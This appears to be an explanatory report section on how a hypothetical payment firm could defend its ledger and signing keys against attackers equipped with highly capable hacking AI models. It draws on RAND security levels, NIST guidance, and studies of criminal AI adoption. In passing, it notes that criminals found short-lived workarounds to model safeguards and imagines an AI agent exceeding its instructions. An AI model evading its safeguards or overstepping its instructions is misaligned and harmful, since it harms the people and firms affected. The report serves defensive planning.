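Before scoring any events, Marlbeck has to decide how long it could survive without its main service. Paulsen and colleagues recommend considering how long a failure must last before it becomes severe. In an example for electricity companies, Freeman and colleagues treat an outage as low severity if power returns within a day, medium if it takes between one and five days, and high if it takes longer. They expect other organisations to set their own limits.

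Marlbeck can find its limit by working out when the damage becomes permanent. After four hours, shops lose sales or use another service. After a day, some small shops cannot pay their own suppliers. After three days, Marlbeck's contracts allow the banks to move to another processor, and the two largest have told the finance director that they would. Marlbeck might never win them back, so its limit is 72 hours. If a regulator required a shorter limit, that would apply instead.

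If Marlbeck needs eight hours to recognise the attack and decide what to do, and 16 to check the restored ledger against the banks' records, its engineers have 48 of the 72 hours left to rebuild. If they cannot start on the ledger until they have rebuilt the identity system, and each job takes 30 hours, they would need 60 hours and miss the limit, although either job alone would fit. Marlbeck would then have to speed up the work or find a way to restore the ledger without the identity system.

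The limit also exposes a weakness in the £30m estimate, which allowed only £6m for customers who leave. If payments stopped for more than three days and the two largest banks left, the loss could be far greater.

### Theft, corruption and loss of availability

A time limit suits a service that has stopped, but an attacker can also steal data or alter it. The harm depends on which asset the attacker reaches:

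| Asset | Theft | Corruption | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Customers' payments become public | Banks stop trusting the balances | Payments stop |
| Signing keys | The thief can forge payment instructions | Banks reject genuine instructions | Marlbeck cannot instruct the banks |
| Identity system | The thief can log in as staff | An intruder can grant itself any permission | Nobody can log in, even to make repairs |
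| Backups | Customers' payments become public | A restore brings back false entries | No immediate harm |

Marlbeck would probably survive the theft of its ledger, despite fines and bad publicity, but might not survive the ledger being corrupted. For the signing keys, theft is the worst outcome, because the company cannot make them secret again. It would have to replace them and persuade every bank to reject the old ones. Its survival would depend mainly on how quickly the banks could do that or, if the ledger were corrupted, on how long false entries went unnoticed.

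Protection against one kind of harm can make another worse. Spare copies of the signing keys would help if a machine failed, but would also give a thief more places to look. A second ledger that copies every change immediately would keep payments moving after a breakdown, but would copy a false entry just as quickly. Marlbeck's target for backups includes older copies and a comparison with the banks' records to deal with this kind of corruption.

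### Scoring the events

Freeman and colleagues score each event on several criteria, with 0 for no effect, 1 for low, 3 for medium and 5 for high. They multiply each score by a weight, add the results and divide by the highest possible total. In their worked example, a power failure that wrecked a steam turbine scores 38 out of 70, or 54%.

Marlbeck can adapt the criteria. It gives a weight of three each to the share of payments affected, how long they are stopped and how hard it is to trust the system again. It gives a weight of two to the number of systems hit and one to cost. The highest possible total is 60.

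| Event | Payments affected (×3) | Time stopped (×3) | Loss of trust (×3) | Systems hit (×2) | Cost (×1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder takes over the identity system and everything it controls | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Intruder alters the ledger and deletes the backups | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 93% |
| Supplier's update contains malicious code | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 90% |
| Thief copies the signing keys | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 67% |
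| Intruder alters the ledger but the backups survive | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 53% |
| Ransomware hits the office computers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 23% |
| Intruder deletes the backups and does nothing else | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |

Ransomware on the office computers ranked above the attack on the ledger and backups under NIST's 2012 method, but here it ranks close to the bottom. It is still the attack Marlbeck is most likely to suffer, so it isn't safe to ignore. Freeman and colleagues intend their method for threats that ordinary security work cannot deal with, so Marlbeck would need to do that ordinary work as well.

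Deleting the backups scores 10% by itself, but adding it to an attack on the ledger raises the score from 53% to 93%. If Marlbeck had scored its assets one at a time, it would have put the backup controls last. This is a good reason to simulate several failures together, as Kertzner and colleagues recommend.

The percentages are less precise than they look, because every score and weight is a judgement. Marlbeck can check how much the weights matter by making them all equal. The same four events still score above 60%, so the directors can be fairly confident about which events belong on the shortlist.

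### Dependencies outside Marlbeck's control

Two of the systems on Marlbeck's map belong to other companies. Freeman and colleagues accept that a team may have to exclude systems it does not control from its investigation, but they want the team to identify those systems. In later phases, they trace the attacker's route through suppliers. They cite the Havex campaign of 2014, in which attackers altered the update packages for industrial equipment and so reached machines with no internet connection. The same method would work against Marlbeck's payment software, and installing updates within hours would bring the malicious code in sooner.

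A bad update could also stop all processors that used the same product. They would then compete for the supplier's engineers, as they would after a shared zero-day.

OMB requires agencies to write security assessments into their contracts, including those with cloud hosts and contractors that run systems for them. A national government can insist on this, but a company with 900 staff may have to accept a large cloud host's standard terms. Paulsen and colleagues suggest recording how much control an organisation has over each dependency, which helps show where negotiation is worth the effort.

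| Dependency | Marlbeck's control | What Marlbeck can do |
|---|---|---|
| Payment software supplier | Some, as one of its larger customers | Negotiate the right to test security, and try each update on a separate system first |
| Cloud host | Very little | Prepare to run the gateway elsewhere, and practise the move |
| Firm that watches alarms at night | A lot, because Marlbeck can replace it | Limit what the firm's staff can reach |
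| The banks' own systems | None | Agree how to handle urgent payments by hand |

If Marlbeck cannot afford one of these measures, its directors could sign a statement accepting the risk, as the heads of US agencies must. This wouldn't make the company safer, but the directors would know the risk they were accepting.

### Objections to ranking by consequence

Most departments will say that their own systems are critical. If Marlbeck's managers put 40 of its 60 systems on the list, the list would not help them set priorities. To prevent this, the methods tie each system to the mission. Marlbeck's payroll manager may feel strongly about payroll, but if staff are paid three days late, money still moves between shops and banks. Freeman and colleagues also tell teams to change the criteria or weights if the scores are too similar, and to have leaders approve the shortlist.

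These checks would catch most exaggeration, but the experts who score an event often come from the department that would benefit from a high score. Freeman and colleagues recommend discussing unusual scores and recording the reasons. Marlbeck could also fix the length of the shortlist in advance, so that a manager who wanted to add an event would have to argue for removing another.

A company that concentrated on its ledger could leave open a route to it through a minor system, such as an office printer. Under CISA's order, assessors in the US programme can test "related systems", which include any part of the agency's network that the high value asset needs to work. CISA's *High Value Asset Control Overlay* (2021), a catalogue of safeguards, covers attackers' movement from neighbouring systems. CISA recommends that private companies protect the systems an asset depends on as strongly as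 the asset itself.

That answer works well for the identity system but less well for the printer. The ledger doesn't depend on the printer, so the printer would never appear on a dependency map, yet an intruder might still use it to reach the ledger. And if Marlbeck protected every connected machine as strongly as the ledger, almost everything would be a crown jewel again. The third phase of CCE helps more here because the team looks for choke points. If every route from the office to the ledger passes through one connection, Marlbeck can concentrate on that connection or remove it, and the printer then matters much less.

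The hardest objection is that if losing the ledger would close the company, and likelihood doesn't count, directors could justify spending almost any amount to prevent it. They could make the same argument about every other imaginable catastrophe.

Freeman and colleagues use consequence to choose which events to study, but when they choose defences they also consider how well each would work, how difficult the attack would be and whether anyone has already used the technique. They also recommend a thorough cost-benefit analysis before any change. This prevents unlimited spending, but it makes the assessment depend on likelihood again. They assume that attackers will probably try easier routes first, and the routes that are easy for a future model may not be the ones that are easy for people.

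Even so, Marlbeck can make some decisions without estimating probabilities. Turning off the supplier's automatic updates and testing each one first would take a few hours of staff time a month, and would reduce the risk from an event that scored 90%. The directors could approve that immediately. But the ranking shows only what a second data centre would protect, not whether it is worth £8m. To decide that, the directors need either an estimate of likelihood or a separate limit on spending.

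## What protecting crown jewels requires

Marlbeck's directors know which losses could close the company, but not how strong its protection against them has to be. Some security planners decide this by choosing an attacker tier, a class of attacker defined by skill, money and time, and building defences to stop anyone up to that tier. Engineers can then design for that tier and testers can check the defences against it, without anyone having to guess how often an attack will come.

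Choosing a tier also answers the main complaint about the CSF, that two companies can claim the same outcome with very different defences. RAND (2024) observes in *Securing AI Model Weights* that general frameworks have moved away from fixed levels so that each organisation can set its own. RAND thinks this is reasonable for a company whose failures mainly hurt itself, but Marlbeck's failures would also hurt shops and banks that had no say in its choice. However, a company that follows a fixed level's standard list can miss a weakness specific to itself.

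### RAND's attacker tiers

RAND set out to describe what it would take to stop someone stealing a frontier model's weights. It interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and grouped attacks into five tiers, which it calls operational capacities. The SaferAI team borrowed them for its scenarios. In full, they cover more than money:

| Tier | People | Time | Budget for one operation | What they start with |
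|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1m | Major attack infrastructure or, for the insider, access |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10m | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
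| 5 | 1,000 people with knowledge years ahead of the public's | Years | $1bn | State resources and access built up over decades |

RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 tier 4 operations a year. Tier 5 covers only the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

Each tier has a matching security level, a set of protections that should stop attackers up to that tier. To build the levels, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights and asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each tier. It then assigned each protection to the level matching the lowest tier that could carry out the attack it prevents. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably beyond tiers 1 to 3 but feasible for tier 4 or 5, so a company that has planned only for criminals may never have considered them.

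### What changes between levels 3, 4 and 5

The levels are cumulative. At level 3, the company reduces what an attacker can reach and assumes that some attackers have access or knowledge it did not expect. Staff use the weights only through a restricted program, sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, and the company watches for disloyal insiders. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", and that whether a particular flaw exists there is a detail.

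At level 4, RAND's recommendations no longer rely on ordinary software at critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave and protects the monitoring logs. Confidential computing protects the weights while they are in use, because the chip processing them shields them from the rest of the machine. The security team must be able to find zero-days itself.

Level 5 adds a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, mathematical checks on key hardware, and suppliers that are in-house or extremely reliable. Security takes priority when it conflicts with keeping the system running. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach this level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

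The number of independent security layers also rises, from two at level 3 to four and then eight. If each layer has a 10% chance of failing, an attacker gets through two layers one time in 100 and eight layers one time in 100 million. But if a model could find flaws so easily that each layer failed 90% of the time, it would get through two layers 81% of the time and eight layers 43% of the time. More software of the same kind would give Marlbeck little extra protection, so it needs some layers that do not depend on software being free of flaws.

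RAND's experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a tier 5 operation. The upper levels are therefore based on informed opinion about what should work, and have no record of stopping such attackers.

### From model weights to a ledger

The tiers apply easily to Marlbeck because they describe attackers, not what the attackers want. Many of the protections also apply, such as limiting access and checking suppliers, but others depend on properties specific to model weights.

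An asset's size affects how it can be protected. With a hardware limit of one megabyte a second, copying out a two-terabyte AI model would take 23 days, which gives defenders time to notice. A 32-byte signing key would take a fraction of a second, but it is small enough to stay permanently inside a device that never reveals it. Marlbeck can already buy such a device for its keys, and RAND wants researchers to develop similar ones for AI models.

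RAND's 2024 levels also cover only theft, not the corruption and loss of availability that Marlbeck fears most for its ledger. The level 5 rule that security comes before availability would be hard for Marlbeck to follow, because its banks may leave after 72 hours without payments.

The protections needed can change a lot from one asset to another. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same tiers to the research ideas behind AI models, which a person can give away in a conversation. It had to add six kinds of attack, including eavesdropping on staff and drawing secrets out of them, and it made dividing up knowledge the central protection. It also allows an organisation to choose different levels for different assets, so Marlbeck could choose one level for its signing keys and another for its website.

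### Later work on level 5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit working with AI developers, data centre companies and government specialists, wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), puts the weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. Only tested and signed code runs there. A physical limit restricts how much data can leave an enclave, and staff carry larger transfers on encrypted disks. Links between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic.

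Thiergart and colleagues cover theft, corruption and loss of availability. They concentrate on work that takes years, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, because a company that starts after the danger appears will be too late. They leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material in incoming data, and whether long-distance links can withstand an attack by a state at all.

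RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes level 5 buildings for running finished models and argues that builders could start now with proven technology. The proposal is limited to buildings with fixed software, few connections and very few people allowed inside, and RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response, not for general use. The strongest protection is easier to achieve for a system with a narrow job, such as signing payments.

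Official work is at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is a NIST draft published in July. The agenda for a NIST workshop that month includes talks on the level 5 draft and on a RAND standard for level 3 (NIST, 2026). The level 3 standard may be more useful to ordinary companies.

### How secure the AI developers are

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below RAND's security level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

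The claim rests on two unnamed people and one named expert, and the security reviews behind it are not public. RAND does not prescribe which level a company should reach, so level 3 is not a required minimum. Still, Anthropic had conceded part of the point months earlier. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that the company accepted in its August risk report that its security could not counter sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques. RAND puts insiders in tier 3, so a weakness against them is consistent with the newspaper's account.

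The worry also predates the current models. According to a report covered in Time's 2025 article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, neither AI companies nor their data centres could prevent states from stealing model weights.

For Marlbeck, this makes the theft of a powerful model a realistic route to an attack. It also gives some idea of what the higher levels involve. Rosen says that better protection would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting staff access, which could slow the companies' research. The companies have far more money than Marlbeck but a harder job, because many researchers need to work with the weights every day, whereas hardly anyone needs to handle a signing key.

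### Which tier an extreme model belongs to

RAND's scale assumes that each tier can do everything the tiers below it can. An extreme model would break that assumption because it would supply only some of what a state has.

| What a tier 5 operation has | Would the model supply it? |
|---|---|
| Expert hackers | Yes, as many copies as its user can pay to run |
| New zero-days | Yes |
| Bribed or planted staff | Partly. It could find and approach candidates, but someone inside has to agree |
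| Entry to buildings | No |
| Tampered hardware | No |
| Tapped cables and legal cover | No |

The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly thought that attacks through shared software were feasible for almost anyone. They thought tampering with hardware was harder because it takes physical access, contacts in manufacturing or a long-term presence, which most amateurs lack.

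A criminal gang with an extreme model might therefore be tier 5 in a network attack but tier 3 in a physical one. A state with the same model would be tier 5 in both. Marlbeck could reasonably aim for level 4 against network attacks and level 3 for people and premises. Its directors would accept in writing that a determined state might still get in.

Splitting the target this way is risky. RAND warns that extra strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. For example, a gang that cannot hack the signing keys may try to bribe someone who uses them. Marlbeck would have to meet level 3 properly, including its protections against insiders, before claiming any credit for level 4.

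### What still works when flaws are easy to find

Two NIST guides are useful here because they cover defence against skilled attackers who get in and stay. SP 800-172, from 2021, is for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. It aims to make systems hard to penetrate, limit the damage an intruder can do, and design systems to survive an attack. SP 800-160 Volume 2 is for engineers, and describes how to build systems that can anticipate an attack, withstand it, recover and adapt. Neither guide depends on knowing in advance which flaw an attacker will use. The protections below follow the same approach, and each is judged by what it would still do against an attacker who can find a flaw in any software it can reach.

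Removing a connection is the surest of these measures, as with Marlbeck's old supplier portal. But people still carry updates and files to disconnected machines, and RAND lists attacks that reach disconnected networks among the known ones. The ledger also has to stay connected because it records payments all day.

One compromise is a data diode, a link whose hardware can send signals in only one direction. If Marlbeck's ledger sends a copy of every entry through a diode to a separate recording machine, an intruder in the ledger gets no reply from that machine and cannot log in to it. The intruder could still send a malicious entry that exploits a flaw in how the machine reads data. The machine should therefore do almost nothing except add entries to a file, and should have no command for deleting them.

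Keeping keys in hardware prevents an intruder from copying them but not from misusing them. Marlbeck could keep its keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs what it receives without ever releasing the key. An intruder who controls the payment software can still have the module sign false instructions, but only until Marlbeck removes the intruder. A thief with a copy of the key could continue forging instructions after that. The module can prevent forgery during the intrusion only if it checks each instruction before signing it.

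SP 800-172 calls for approval by two people before critical or sensitive operations. This protects against an unknown flaw only if an intruder cannot use it to compromise both approvals. If the approvers use identical laptops on the same network, the same exploit can work on both. If both approvers trust a screen that the intruder controls, they will unknowingly approve a forged instruction. Marlbeck would need two approval devices from different makers, each reading the instruction directly. This follows the idea, in both NIST guides, of using different kinds of component so that a single attack does not work on all of them.

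Keeping trusted code to a minimum leaves fewer flaws to find. Suppose software contains one exploitable flaw in every 10,000 lines. A payment system of five million lines would have about 500, while a signing checker of 5,000 lines would have an even chance of having one. Engineers can also read all 5,000 lines, which nobody can do with five million.

Separate administration would help Marlbeck meet its target that an intruder should not be able to destroy the backups just by controlling the identity system. The staff who run the backups would use accounts and computers outside that system, so the intruder would have to find another way in. An extreme model might find one quickly if those computers are online, so they should connect only to the backup equipment.

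An intruder cannot reach an offline backup while it is disconnected, however many flaws its software has. The backup is vulnerable when Marlbeck connects it to make a new copy. With two sets of disks, Marlbeck can always keep one disconnected. It still needs its older copies and the banks' own records to deal with false entries.

Rehearsed rebuilding requires clean machines, installation disks kept offline and staff who have done the work before. SP 800-172 includes regularly restoring systems from a known, trusted state, which can also remove an undetected intruder. But restoring the same software also restores the flaw that let the intruder in, and Marlbeck may still not know what that flaw is.

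### Proofs that software cannot crash

Another defence against easily found flaws is to prove that a program has none of a particular kind. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program behaves as specified for every permitted input, whereas ordinary tests try only some inputs. Formal verification has been laborious, and verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

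Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude did formal verification work on 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The researchers started from fuzz tests, which feed a library many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that the tests could not crash on any input within set limits, though in some cases it had to repair the library first. Some of the bugs it found had gone unnoticed for years.

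EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points to the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of chip, RISC-V, running Linux. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but do not cover every function in each library. A program that never crashes can still make other errors, such as sending a payment to the wrong person.

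Marlbeck could ask for a computer-checked proof that its small signing checker never signs a batch without two valid approvals. This could make the checker much safer, though it would not make the whole payment system safe. A model searching for a way to break this rule would find no flaw in the proven code, so it would have to attack something outside the proof, such as the chip, the settings or an approver. Someone also has to state the rule correctly, because the computer checks only the rule it is given.

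### Weaknesses in cryptography

Hardware cannot protect a secret key that an attacker can work out mathematically. A digital signature system uses a secret key to make signatures and a public key that anyone can use to check them. The system is safe only if nobody can work out the secret key from the public one. An attacker who did so could forge Marlbeck's instructions without access to its equipment.

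This risk became more pressing in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies describe no immediate threat to the public and have not published the details. Mehta cites US officials as saying that the affected standards help secure financial systems, so Marlbeck should assume it uses some of them.

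The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say that NIST's post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies had planned to switch to these methods several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple and others have joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast switch.

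On 30 November, Anthropic published an attack on some problems involving structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. The attack needs a large quantum computer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that using the attack against the current standards would take vastly more computation than attacks that were already far out of reach. It matters because it means that making the standards larger would add less security than people had thought. The panel expects the attack to improve. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

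The panel's advice is to keep moving to the new standards, since the old methods are much easier for a quantum computer to break. It also recommends:

- choosing the highest security level that each use can support;
- combining two methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both;
- designing systems so that staff can replace a method quickly.

The advice is most urgent for data that must stay secret for years. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and read it once a way to break the encryption becomes available. Suppose Marlbeck needs two years to change its encryption and must keep payment records secret for seven. The records it sends on the last day before the change must stay secret until nine years from now. If attackers could break the old encryption in three years, they could read everything they had recorded before the change. Finishing in six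 months would move 18 months of traffic to the new encryption sooner, but would not protect traffic already recorded.

Signatures are different because Marlbeck's payment instructions last only a day, so a future break would not let anyone redirect last year's payments. Marlbeck only has to change its keys before an attacker can use them to forge signatures. But it cannot do this alone, because every bank must be able to check the new signatures. It should begin by listing where it uses the old methods and asking the banks when they will support the new ones. Any signing module it buys now should support both, or it may need replacing within a year or two.

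### A feasible set for Marlbeck

Marlbeck cannot build a level 5 data centre, but it does not need one to protect a ledger and a few keys. Suppose it sends instructions to the banks in 12 batches a day. The measures below have invented costs and leave out the change of cryptography, whose cost depends largely on the banks.

| Protection | To set up | Each year | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
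| Signing module with a small checker | £350,000 | £60,000 | New or changed shop accounts wait a day |
| Two people approve each batch | £50,000 | £60,000 | Each batch waits ten minutes |
| One-way copy of the ledger | £200,000 | £30,000 | Almost none |
| Separate administration of ledger and backups | £100,000 | £80,000 | Routine changes take longer |
| Two sets of offline backups | £150,000 | £40,000 | Someone changes the disks daily |
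| Clean machines and two rebuilding exercises a year | £150,000 | £120,000 | 20 staff lose two days each time |
| Total | £1m | £390,000 | |

Approving the batches takes two people ten minutes each, 12 times a day. That is four hours of work a day, or nearly one full-time job over a year. The approvers cannot approve every payment separately, so they compare the totals for each bank with totals calculated from the shops' own records.

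Checking totals alone would miss an intruder who sends the right amount to the wrong account at the same bank. The checker therefore also blocks any payment to an account that is not on a list of registered shop accounts. Adding an account to the list takes two approvals and a day's wait. Shops that change banks will complain about the delay, but it gives Marlbeck time to confirm the change by phoning them on a number it already holds.

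Suppose a model with extreme hacking ability takes over the payment gateway, the identity system and the live ledger in one night. It can stop payments and fill the ledger with false entries. It cannot copy the signing keys, and to get a false batch signed it would have to deceive two people who use separate devices. It also cannot erase the one-way copy or the disks on the shelf, so Marlbeck still has the means to restore its service.

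One remaining weakness is that approvers may stop checking batches after seeing hundreds of correct ones. Marlbeck could test for this by occasionally inserting a false batch, in a test version that the module will never sign, and seeing who notices.

The intruder could also return through the same unknown flaw. Recognition, rebuilding and checking already use all 72 hours of Marlbeck's limit, so a second attack would take the company past it. Marlbeck should therefore rehearse restoring only the ledger, the signing module and direct lines to the largest banks, leaving the website and office computers off until it knows how the intruder got in.

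## The case for a proportionate response

The protections Marlbeck could feasibly buy would cost £1m to set up and £390,000 a year to run. Its finance director might accept that they would work and still object to the price, because a model could be able to break into networks without anyone using it on Marlbeck. Several researchers make a similar argument about AI and hacking in general. Most of them accept that models are capable and improving, but treat capability as only one of the conditions for harm.

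### The other conditions for harm

For a criminal attack on Marlbeck to pay, a gang has to adopt the model, choose Marlbeck, have a way to turn access into money, and get past the company's response. The finance director could put a number on each condition. All of these are invented:

| Condition | Share | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs able to obtain the model | | 200 gangs |
| Adopt it for serious attacks | 10% | 20 gangs |
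| Choose Marlbeck in a given year | 5% | 1 attack a year |
| Have a way to turn access into money | 50% | 0.5 attacks a year |
| Get past Marlbeck's response | 20% | 0.1 successes a year |

That is one success every ten years. If a stronger model got past Marlbeck's response 80% of the time, the rate would rise to four every ten years. This is a large increase, but testing the model's hacking ability would have helped the finance director with only the last row.

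There is some evidence that profit depends on more than skill. Murray and colleagues consulted experts about ransomware against small firms, and the experts agreed strongly that the victim's finances, backups and insurance limit the ransom more than the attacker's sophistication does. Skill at breaking codes, for example, does little to help an attacker negotiate. But some attackers don't need a profit. A hostile state may only want payments to stop, and an AI agent that exceeds its instructions may harm Marlbeck without trying to gain anything from it.

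### Adding adoption and impact to capability

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, turn this argument into a framework. They work at the technology company Cisco, and they object to researchers who treat a high score on a hacking test as direct evidence of risk. A risk assessment has to identify a hazard, estimate how often it will occur and estimate the consequences. A test identifies the hazard and gives only part of the evidence on frequency. Their framework adds seven factors:

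| | Factor | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Cost | Does AI make existing attacks much cheaper? |
| | Scale | Can one attacker hit many targets at once? |
| | Ease of use | Can someone with little expertise use it? |
| | Evasion | Does it get past defences at least as well as current methods? |
| Impact | Type of attacker | Are its users both capable and set on serious harm? |
| | Novelty | Does it allow attacks that were impossible before? |
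| | Number of attackers | Can less skilled people now do what used to take experts? |

Phishing shows why adoption needs separate evidence. The FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, even though language models write fluent emails cheaply and ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022. Another group's count rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what held phishers back. They also cite the researcher Cormac Herley, who argues that scammers make their emails unconvincing on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, researchers who test how convincingly a model writes are measuring the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that adoption may simply have been gradual.

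Their case study covers a common kind of misuse, in which an intruder asks a chatbot for help with small technical jobs. They wrote 100 neutrally worded requests, such as how to search a Linux system for secret keys, and tested them on three frontier models of the time, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the requests and gave correct answers to between 33% and 55%. When the requests revealed a malicious purpose, compliance fell to between 64% and 81%.

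Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate because the models' help sped up known techniques without making attacks much cheaper or letting a beginner complete one. The scores alone might seem more alarming, since the models rarely refused and were often right. The framework has no weights or formula, so the rating is a judgement and another assessor could reach a different one.

The rating also covers only old models used in a limited way. Lukošiūtė and Swanda say they would worry more about a freely downloadable model with much higher accuracy, or a tool that automated what ransomware gangs do once inside a network. A cheap model with the abilities of the autonomous case would be rated a greater risk on cost, scale and ease of use. The framework is therefore not reassuring in itself, and Marlbeck would have to reapply it to each new kind of model.

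One objection is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will take up, so researchers should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda agree that their list is probably incomplete, but reply that researchers still have to choose what to work on. They point out that researchers had spent a decade and written thousands of papers on images altered mathematically to fool AI vision systems, yet they knew of no documented case of a malicious attacker doing real harm with one. People who wanted to fool a camera used simpler tricks, such as wearing a mask.

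### Finding the stages that AI makes cheaper

A team at Google DeepMind uses cost to connect a model's abilities to the attacks it might change. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main danger is a sudden fall in the cost of a stage that used to be slow, expensive or beyond most attackers. Their method has four steps:

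1. **Collect typical attacks.** The team drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, along with reports of other incidents. It counts seven typical attack chains and describes six: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, slipping commands into a website's database, and zero-day attacks.
2. **Find the bottlenecks.** Each chain has up to seven stages, from scouting the target to stealing or damaging data. For each stage, the team considers the time, effort and knowledge an attacker needs, and how hard it is to repeat the stage against many targets.
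3. **Test those stages.** With outside organisations, the team wrote 50 new challenges, so that the model could not have seen the answers in training.
4. **Estimate the saving.** The results feed into an overall score for how far the model cuts attackers' costs. The team compares this to measuring inflation with a basket of goods, and would update the basket as attacks change.

The scores are now out of date. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50 challenges and none of the 12 hardest, and the team concluded that it could not carry out a whole attack, but later models have taken over entire test networks. The published results also give the share of challenges solved, not the hours or money saved, so the fourth step is only partly done.

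The method is still useful because it covers parts of an attack that other tests neglect. Rodriguez and colleagues found that researchers focused on discovering and exploiting flaws and paid less attention to how well a model avoids detection or keeps its access. In the recorded attempts, attackers mostly used AI to work faster and at a larger scale, for example by researching known flaws, writing scripts or sorting through documents. However, Google can record only what it sees, so its data might miss a gang running a downloaded model in private.

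Marlbeck could use the same method on an attempt to steal money with false payment instructions:

| Stage | Main cost to a gang today | Would a very capable model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | Weeks of expert work | Mostly |
| Learn how the payment software works | Months of study, or inside knowledge | Partly |
| Get a false batch approved | Deceiving two people on separate devices | Only a little |
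| Move the money before banks freeze it | Accounts and accomplices in several countries | Only a little |

The second row is uncertain. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, Mythos was strongest on widely used software and weakest on unusual or old systems. That partly protects Marlbeck's ledger, but the Alliance warns that the model may succeed if someone, such as a former employee of the software supplier, provides the missing knowledge.

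The finance director might be calm about theft because of the last two rows, but they are no reason to be calm about sabotage. An attacker who only wants to corrupt the ledger can skip both.

### What criminals have done with AI

The best evidence on adoption comes from criminals' conversations. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a Cambridge University archive of cybercrime forums for discussions of AI. They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025, sorted them by topic with software, and analysed about 3,200 closely.

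Hughes and colleagues found a lot of interest in AI but little disruption. Beginners gained little from AI coding tools because they could already get ready-made scripts. Skilled users saved some time looking up errors, then spent some of it checking the AI's code. AI had made the most difference in businesses that were already highly automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using AI agents to run the administrative side of cybercrime, and they would have expected a market in such tools if they worked well.

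Hughes and colleagues explain this by arguing that technical skill was not the main limit on cybercrime. Like small technology companies, gangs buy most of their tools, and their success depends on logistics, customers and getting the money out. Developers' safeguards also helped. They did not stop determined users, but after 2024 forum members complained that it was hard to find a workaround that lasted more than a week. The researchers summarise their advice to industry, policymakers and police as "don't panic".

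This is strong evidence about ordinary criminals up to the end of 2025. It doesn't cover closed groups or states, and successful gangs may not discuss their methods on an open forum. It also predates Mythos and the other models of 2026. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a major innovation could change the situation that year, and they expect new criminal markets to appear if legitimate businesses learn to automate work fully with agents.

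### Human and organisational limits

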